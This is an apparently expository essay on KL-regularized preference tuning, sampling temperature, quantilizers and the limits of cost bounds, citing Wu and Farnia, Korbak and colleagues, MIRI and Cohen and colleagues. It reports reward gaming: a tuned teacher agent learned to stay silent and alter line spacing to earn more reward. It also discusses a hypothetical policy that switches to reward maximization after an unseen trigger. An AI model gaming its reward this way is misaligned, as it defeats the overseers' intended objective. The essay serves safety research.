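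Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, took short passages from a model's training data, let the model continue from the same opening words, and compared how varied the two sets of continuations were. By default, the openings were three tokens long and the continuations two. Their measure is a form of conditional entropy calculated from text embeddings, so it reflects differences in meaning and not just in wording. The model's continuations were less varied than the real ones until the temperature reached about 1.9.

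At that temperature, the model's output had the same entropy as the real continuations but a different distribution. About 93 percent of the output fell within the range of the real continuations. A separate language model assigned the output a lower probability than the real text, with an average negative log-likelihood of 4.94 compared with 4.68.

This test used OLMo-1B, which has had no preference tuning, so the result is not direct evidence about undoing RLHF or DPO. But it shows that a model trained only to imitate its data can need a temperature well above 1 to match the variety of that data by this measure. If a tuned model also needed T = 1.9, the same test on its reference model would be necessary before attributing that to preference tuning.

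Wu and Farnia present their own method as the better fix. It generates ten continuations for each opening and gives more weight to the underrepresented ones, while staying as close as possible to the original samples. With this method, 98 percent of the output fell within the range of real text, and the negative log-likelihood dropped to 3.71, which they count as an improvement. But the real text scored 4.68, so on that measure the reweighted output is further from human writing than the high-temperature output was, this time because it is too predictable.

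## Whether a sharpened model still selects by likelihood

At a low temperature, a preference-tuned model selects responses by a mixture of likelihood and reward. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this. Some see the model as a predictor that has updated on new evidence, and others see it as a decision-maker that should settle on its best option. The disagreement matters for safety because people often rely on the tuned model's closeness to an imitative model to keep its outputs ordinary.

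### The tuned model as an updated prediction

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted policy as a Bayesian posterior. The reference model gives the prior probabilities, and the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence used to revise them.

In the three-response example, the evidence could be that a rater accepts the response. Subtracting 3 from every score leaves the tuned model unchanged and gives A, B and C scores of −3, −1.5 and 0. With β = 1, exp(r/β) is then 0.05 for A, 0.22 for B and 1 for C, and we can treat these values as the probability that the rater accepts each response. The rater would then accept about 14 percent of draws from the reference model. The accepted draws would be A, B and C in the proportions 0.25, 0.40 and 0.36, exactly as in the tuned model at T = 1.

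Sampling at T = 0.5 squares both the prior and the evidence. Halving β squares only the evidence, which makes sense as a Bayesian update because it corresponds to requiring two independent raters to accept the response. Squaring the prior has no such interpretation, so the sharpened model's distribution is not the posterior a Bayesian would reach after seeing more of the same evidence.

In the zero-temperature limit, the model always produces the response with the highest posterior probability, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Choosing this response is a decision about how to use the posterior. Korbak and colleagues note that for text, such outputs are "frequently of poor quality" and that methods which use the whole distribution can do much better. One of their examples is self-consistency, which samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. Suppose a model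 writes "7" with probability 0.3, and gives the answer 8 in ten different wordings with probability 0.07 each. The MAP estimate is 7, although the model gives 8 a total probability of 0.7.

### Should a model settle on one answer?

The dispute described earlier, in the comments on the paper's blog version, is about this limit. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was the reader who argued for settling on a single output. He accepted that randomness can help when someone draws several outputs and combines them, but even then he preferred a reward for solving the problem given that the earlier attempts had failed. He valued the KL penalty mainly because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

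The commenter who wanted the tuned model to remain a conditional distribution of the original model added that staying close to existing data is a principled choice if the goal is to predict the world well.

In his replies, Korbak also argued for keeping the prior because web text may already reflect much of what people value, so a reward model that works only on similar text can be good enough. He thought the disagreement was about purpose, since a decision-maker may need only the best action, while a source of knowledge may benefit from staying close to human writing. A critic answered that the post had never explained why settling on a truly optimal output would be bad, and that anyone who wants variety should put it into the objective. Jacob Hilton, who worked on the overoptimization experiments described earlier, expected most reasonable methods to work as long as training changes models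 only a little.

Greedy decoding of a tuned model doesn't fully satisfy either side. It produces a single output, as Christiano wanted, but it maximizes r + β log π_ref, so it can choose a common response over a better one. The chosen output is the "best" one only if likelihood is evidence of quality. That assumption may be reasonable for a factual question that most people answer correctly, but it is much less so for a choice between two wordings. Greedy decoding also doesn't preserve the conditional distribution that the other side wanted, because sharpening changes the prior as well as the evidence.

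### Every distribution maximizes some score

Both camps can describe any model in their own terms. For any model π that gives every response some probability, the distribution that maximizes E[log π] + H, where H is the distribution's entropy, is π itself. Without the entropy term, the optimum is π's most probable response. A pure imitator decoded greedily therefore also maximizes a score, which is the likelihood that people would write the text. Korbak and colleagues make a related point when they call the reinforcement-learning view of KL-regularized tuning "just a redescription" that holds for one particular reward.

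So the formula can't distinguish likelihood-based from utility-based selection, and the difference must lie in what the score measures. An accurate imitator's log-likelihood measures how often people write something, which anyone can check against more human text. A learned reward estimates raters' approval, and more human text can't reveal its errors, since a response may score well because it is unlike anything people write.

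If the ratings changed but human writing stayed the same, a pure imitator's greedy output would not change. But in the three-response example with β = 1, raising C's score by 0.11 switches the tuned model's greedy output from B to C, as does raising the share of people who write C from 5 to 5.6 percent. The sharpened model's output therefore depends on both the ratings and how often people write each response. Selecting by reward and selecting by likelihood produce the same ranking only in special cases, such as when reward rises linearly with log-likelihood.

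### A bound that doesn't depend on the score

Comparing guarantees might settle the question if labels can't. If a model imitates people accurately, sampling from it at T = 1 guarantees that it gives harmful responses no more often than they do. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked for a way to relax this guarantee by a known amount. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her proposal, the quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best 10 percent.

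The quantilizer's cost bound follows from one number, the largest ratio between the new distribution and the trusted one:

M = max over y of π(y)/π_ref(y)

Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. It can be unknown to everyone involved. Then

E_π[c] = Σ π_ref(y) × (π(y)/π_ref(y)) × c(y) ≤ M × E_ref[c],

because replacing each ratio with the largest one can only increase the sum. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of everything in the top fraction by 1/q and drops the rest, so M = 1/q. Its expected cost is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01. Nobody can prove a smaller multiple without knowing something about the cost, since all of it might fall on the response with the largest ratio.

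The quantilizer also gets the most utility for a given M. The probabilities must sum to one and none may rise by more than a factor of M, so the best policy multiplies the probabilities of the highest-scoring responses by M until the total reaches one.

The number M also connects the bound to the Bayesian reading. Suppose we draw responses from the reference model and keep each with probability π(y)/(M × π_ref(y)), which is never more than 1. The kept responses follow π exactly and make up a share 1/M of all draws. Any model with a finite M, including a sharpened one, is therefore the reference model conditioned on the response being kept. In this sense, it is easy for a tuned model to remain a conditional of the original, and the value of this requirement for safety depends on how rare the condition is. In the example at T = 1, we kept 14 percent of the draws, so M is about 7.1.

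The table gives the ratio for each response in the three-response example. Where a row mentions the tuned model, β is 1.

| Method | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, greedy | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned model, T = 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 7.1 | 1.66 |
| Tuned model, T = 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 1.78 |
| Tuned model, T = 0.1 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.86 |
| Tuned model, T → 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 1.50 |
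| Quantilizer, q = 0.25 | 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 1.80 |
| Highest reward only | 0 | 0 | 20 | 3.00 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 hardly changes the worst case. Greedy decoding, the zero-temperature limit, has a lower M than ordinary sampling because the extra weight on likelihood eventually rules out C, the rarest response. If β were below about 0.93, greedy decoding would choose C, and M would be 20, the same as for pure reward maximization.

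Here the quantilizer gets more reward than the greedy tuned model at the same M. It matches the expected reward of the tuned model at T = 1 with an M of about 3.2, while the tuned model's M is 7.1.

### Why a KL penalty gives a weaker bound

A KL penalty, sometimes described as a soft form of quantilization, also keeps a model near a trusted distribution, but it limits only the average logarithm of the ratio between the model's probabilities and the trusted ones. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* treats both methods as penalties on Rényi divergence, a measure of distance between distributions with an adjustable order. Penalizing it at order 1, where it equals the KL divergence, gives the tilted policy, and penalizing it at infinite order, where it equals the logarithm of the largest ratio, M, gives a quantilizer. At lower orders, the optimal policy may make some actions far more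 probable than the trusted distribution does.

For example, suppose a harmful event has a probability of one in a million under the reference model. If M is at most e^10 (about 22,000), the event can happen at most 2.2 percent of the time. If instead the KL divergence is 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the event can happen up to about 76 percent of the time, because almost all of the divergence can come from this one event.

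The same post gives the example of a program that can solve a Sudoku puzzle but can't imitate the way a human would solve it, so its imitation of human play rarely produces a solution. A quantilizer based on that imitation will also rarely solve the puzzle unless q is tiny. A policy with a KL penalty may solve it, but perhaps by a method to which the imitation assigns extremely low probability.

A sharpened tuned model is on the KL side of this divide. It is the optimum for a smaller KL coefficient, βT, and a reward with a bonus for likely text, as shown earlier. The bonus often makes rare responses less likely, but it doesn't cap the ratio.

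*Explained simply quantilizers* describes a quantilizer's chance of doing something extreme as minuscule, but this holds only if extreme actions are rare enough in the trusted distribution to stay rare after their probability is multiplied by 1/q. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the ratios multiply across decisions. Always choosing an action that had probability 0.7 gives a ratio of only 1.4 per decision, but about 1,250 over 20 decisions in a row.

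*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing a language model, with the model itself as the trusted distribution, probably gains little. Drawing more samples and keeping the best makes the output more capable only by making it less probable under the model, which weakens the safety guarantee. One commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than the underlying model, and worried more about a training distribution that is unsafe to begin with. Another pointed out that the guarantee fails if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit. A one-in-a-million response that costs 10 million units adds 10 units to the expected cost even before selection raises its probability.

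### How unlikely the greedy choice can be

Greedy decoding of an ideal tuned model has a guarantee of its own. Let y* be the most probable complete response. It maximizes r + β log π_ref, so for any other response y0,

r(y*) + β log π_ref(y*) ≥ r(y0) + β log π_ref(y0).

Rearranging this gives a floor on how likely y* is under the reference model:

π_ref(y*) ≥ π_ref(y0) × exp(−(r(y*) − r(y0))/β)

If any response y0 has a higher reward than the greedy choice y*, the exponential is greater than 1, so y* must be more likely than y0. In the three-response example, comparing B with C shows that B's probability must be at least 0.05 × e^1.5, or about 0.22, and it is 0.25.

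Let y0 be the response that people write most often. The floor is less reassuring when y* has a higher score than y0. The table shows how many times less likely than y0 the greedy choice can be.

| β | y* scores 0.5 higher | y* scores 2 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 485 million |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | 2.4 × 10^17 |

With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 2, the factor in the formula is about 2 in a billion. If the most common response has a probability of 0.04, the floor on the probability of y* is about 8 in 100 billion. This floor gives little protection in practice, because a response that almost nobody would write can easily exceed it.

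The floor depends on β, not on the temperature. It applies to the most probable complete response, which ordinary greedy decoding can miss. If the model doesn't match the tilted policy, the floor holds only for the implicit reward, and training errors can make gaps in that reward much larger than gaps in the reward the developer used.

If β is fixed, a developer who knows the range of the reward can calculate the floor in advance. Lambert explains that the first experiments with RLHF on language models instead adjusted β, by at most 2 percent per update, to reach a target KL divergence. In that case, the value of β at the end of training is the best guess at the exchange rate. Lambert also shows a run of OLMo-2-7B with β = 0, which provides no floor. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he considers healthy. A model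 without a floor may therefore still stay fairly close to its starting point.

### Long responses weaken the guarantee for imitators too

The cost bound is useless for a greedy imitator too, so it would be unfair to judge the tuned model by it. A model that always produces the same response y has an M of 1/π_ref(y). If y has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9 under π_ref, its probability is about 7 in 10 billion and M is about 1.4 billion, even if y is a very ordinary answer.

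The most likely response may not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the single most likely sequence of 200 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has around 120 heads. Sampling at T = 1 reproduces the usual mixture, while maximizing likelihood produces the all-heads sequence, which would almost certainly never come up in practice. The safety argument for imitators depends on staying typical, which is a different goal from selecting for likelihood.

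Part of the problem disappears if we compare the probabilities of classes of responses instead of individual strings. Safety usually depends on whether a response belongs to some class, such as answers that recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine. For any class S, the ratio π(S)/π_ref(S) is at most M and often far smaller. If 70 percent of people would recommend the standard dose, and the greedy answer does too, the ratio for that class is about 1.4, even though the ratio for the exact wording is in the billions.

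But a greedy imitator won't always choose the most common class of response. Suppose one person in a million answers a technical question by pasting the same destructive command, while everyone else writes a helpful answer in their own words. If each helpful answer has a probability of about one in a billion, the pasted command is the most likely single response. The imitator would produce it every time in the limit as sequence-level temperature approaches zero. Ordinary greedy decoding would probably avoid it, because helpful answers have most of the probability at the first token that separates the two classes.

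The greedy imitator therefore has no better formal guarantee than the greedy tuned model, but the risks differ. The imitator chooses a harmful response only when it happens to have high likelihood. Preference tuning raises the probability of responses the reward model overrates, so if these include harmful ones, selection moves towards them. Reward errors of this kind caused gold rewards to fall in the overoptimization experiments described earlier.

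### When the imitator and the people differ

All these bounds measure distance from the imitative model, not from the people it imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this difference can make a KL penalty completely ineffective. Suppose an imitator matches people's behavior except that it gives a probability of one in a thousand to an action they never take, because it can't rule that action out. KL(people ‖ imitator) is then only about 0.001. A tuned model identical to the imitator has a KL penalty of zero, but KL(tuned ‖ people) is infinite.

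The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter ones more weight. For each explanation, another matches it so far but switches to maximizing the reward after some event that has never happened. Past data can't distinguish the two, so the second keeps a share of the imitator's probability that depends only on how many bits it takes to describe the switch. At 30 bits, the share is about one in a billion, and a policy that follows the second explanation incurs a KL penalty of only about 21 nats. After the event, that policy can earn nearly the maximum reward, however carefully the imitated people behaved.

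More training data helps very little. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows extremely slowly.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model. A tuned agent played a teacher in a conversation, and the untuned model played the student. The agent earned more reward when a separate program scored the student's replies as more positive. They limited the total KL divergence from the untuned model to 10 or 20 nats over the 256-token conversation.

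With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because the untuned model is also likely to stay silent once a conversation has fallen silent. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded turns into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour, but the budget was too small for it to get all the way there.

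| Comparison, judged by GPT-3.5-turbo | Share judged "better" |
|---|---|
| Untuned model against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% |
| Untuned model against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% |

Making a behaviour certain when it had a probability of one in 22,000 takes a KL divergence of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly gives a student empty replies in even one in 22,000 real conversations. They conclude that the agent probably moved further from human behaviour than from the imitator. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total KL limit, so they advise developers to watch the total KL divergence instead of the amount per token.

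At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 2 offsets a 20-nat deficit in log-likelihood under the reference model. An offset of this size is not unusual for a tuned model.

Sharpening can also make this kind of silence more likely without any reward. Suppose a model trained only to imitate falls permanently silent with probability e^−10, and otherwise writes 100 tokens, each a choice between two equally likely options. Any particular conversation has a probability of about e^−69, so silence is the most likely single response. Under sequence-level sampling, silence becomes more likely than all the ordinary conversations combined when the temperature is below about 0.86. At T = 0.8, it is more than 100 times as likely. Lowering the token-level temperature instead makes silence rarer in this example, because it sharpens each choice separately and the model must take the unlikely step first. The calculation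 is consistent with the earlier result in which a base model collapsed into very short answers after training to match its own sharpened distribution.

The evidence for the theorem is limited. The idealized imitator is impossible to compute, and the experiment doesn't test every step of the argument. Cohen and colleagues say they have not confirmed that policies with nearly the highest reward are simple to describe. Silence was a simple policy, but its simplicity did not come from being optimal. The researchers ran only three agents with a KL limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, one of which they discarded because it had learned too little. The result shows that a fairly tight KL limit can permit strange behaviour, but not how often.

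*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum discussion of modern reinforcement learning, gives a more hopeful argument. A model will generally not blow up a building to get someone out of it quickly, even for a high reward, unless similar strategies have worked for it before. The argument depends on how the model explores during training, so it could apply even without a KL penalty. But the discussion concedes that this makes such strategies less likely, not impossible, and that the aim should be to limit changes in outcomes rather than in the probabilities of actions.

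Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With the remaining probability, it asks a human for help. If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do, so a KL limit relative to it is at least as strict as one relative to people. Nobody yet knows how to build this imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues accept that it would limit how far a system could surpass human performance.

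### Comparing samples with a sharpened reference model

Someone with both the tuned model and its reference model can check whether selection by likelihood or by reward dominates on a particular prompt by sampling both models at the same low temperature and comparing scores and reference log-likelihoods, as in a temperature sweep. The temperature is the same for both because sharpening alone already makes responses more likely than typical human ones.

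| Tuned responses, compared with sharpened reference responses | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About as likely, with similar scores | Likelihood still decides most choices |
| About as likely, with higher scores | The reward chooses among ordinary responses |
| Much less likely, with higher scores | The reward outweighs likelihood |
| Much less likely, without higher scores | Training error, or a reward other than the one measured |

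Suppose the tuned responses score 2 points higher on average and are 15 nats less likely. At β = 0.1, a 2-point gain offsets a loss of up to 20 nats, so the training objective allows this loss. The outputs may be excellent, but their closeness to human writing no longer provides much protection if the score is wrong.

Small samples usually miss rare harms. A response that appears once in 1,000 draws has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of 100. When developers can anticipate a harm, they do better to write out examples and calculate each one's probability under each model. With token-level temperature, this takes one pass through each model, with the tuned model's logits divided by T before the softmax. The ratio between the two probabilities shows how much tuning and sharpening together have raised the probability of that response, even if neither model produces it during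 the test.
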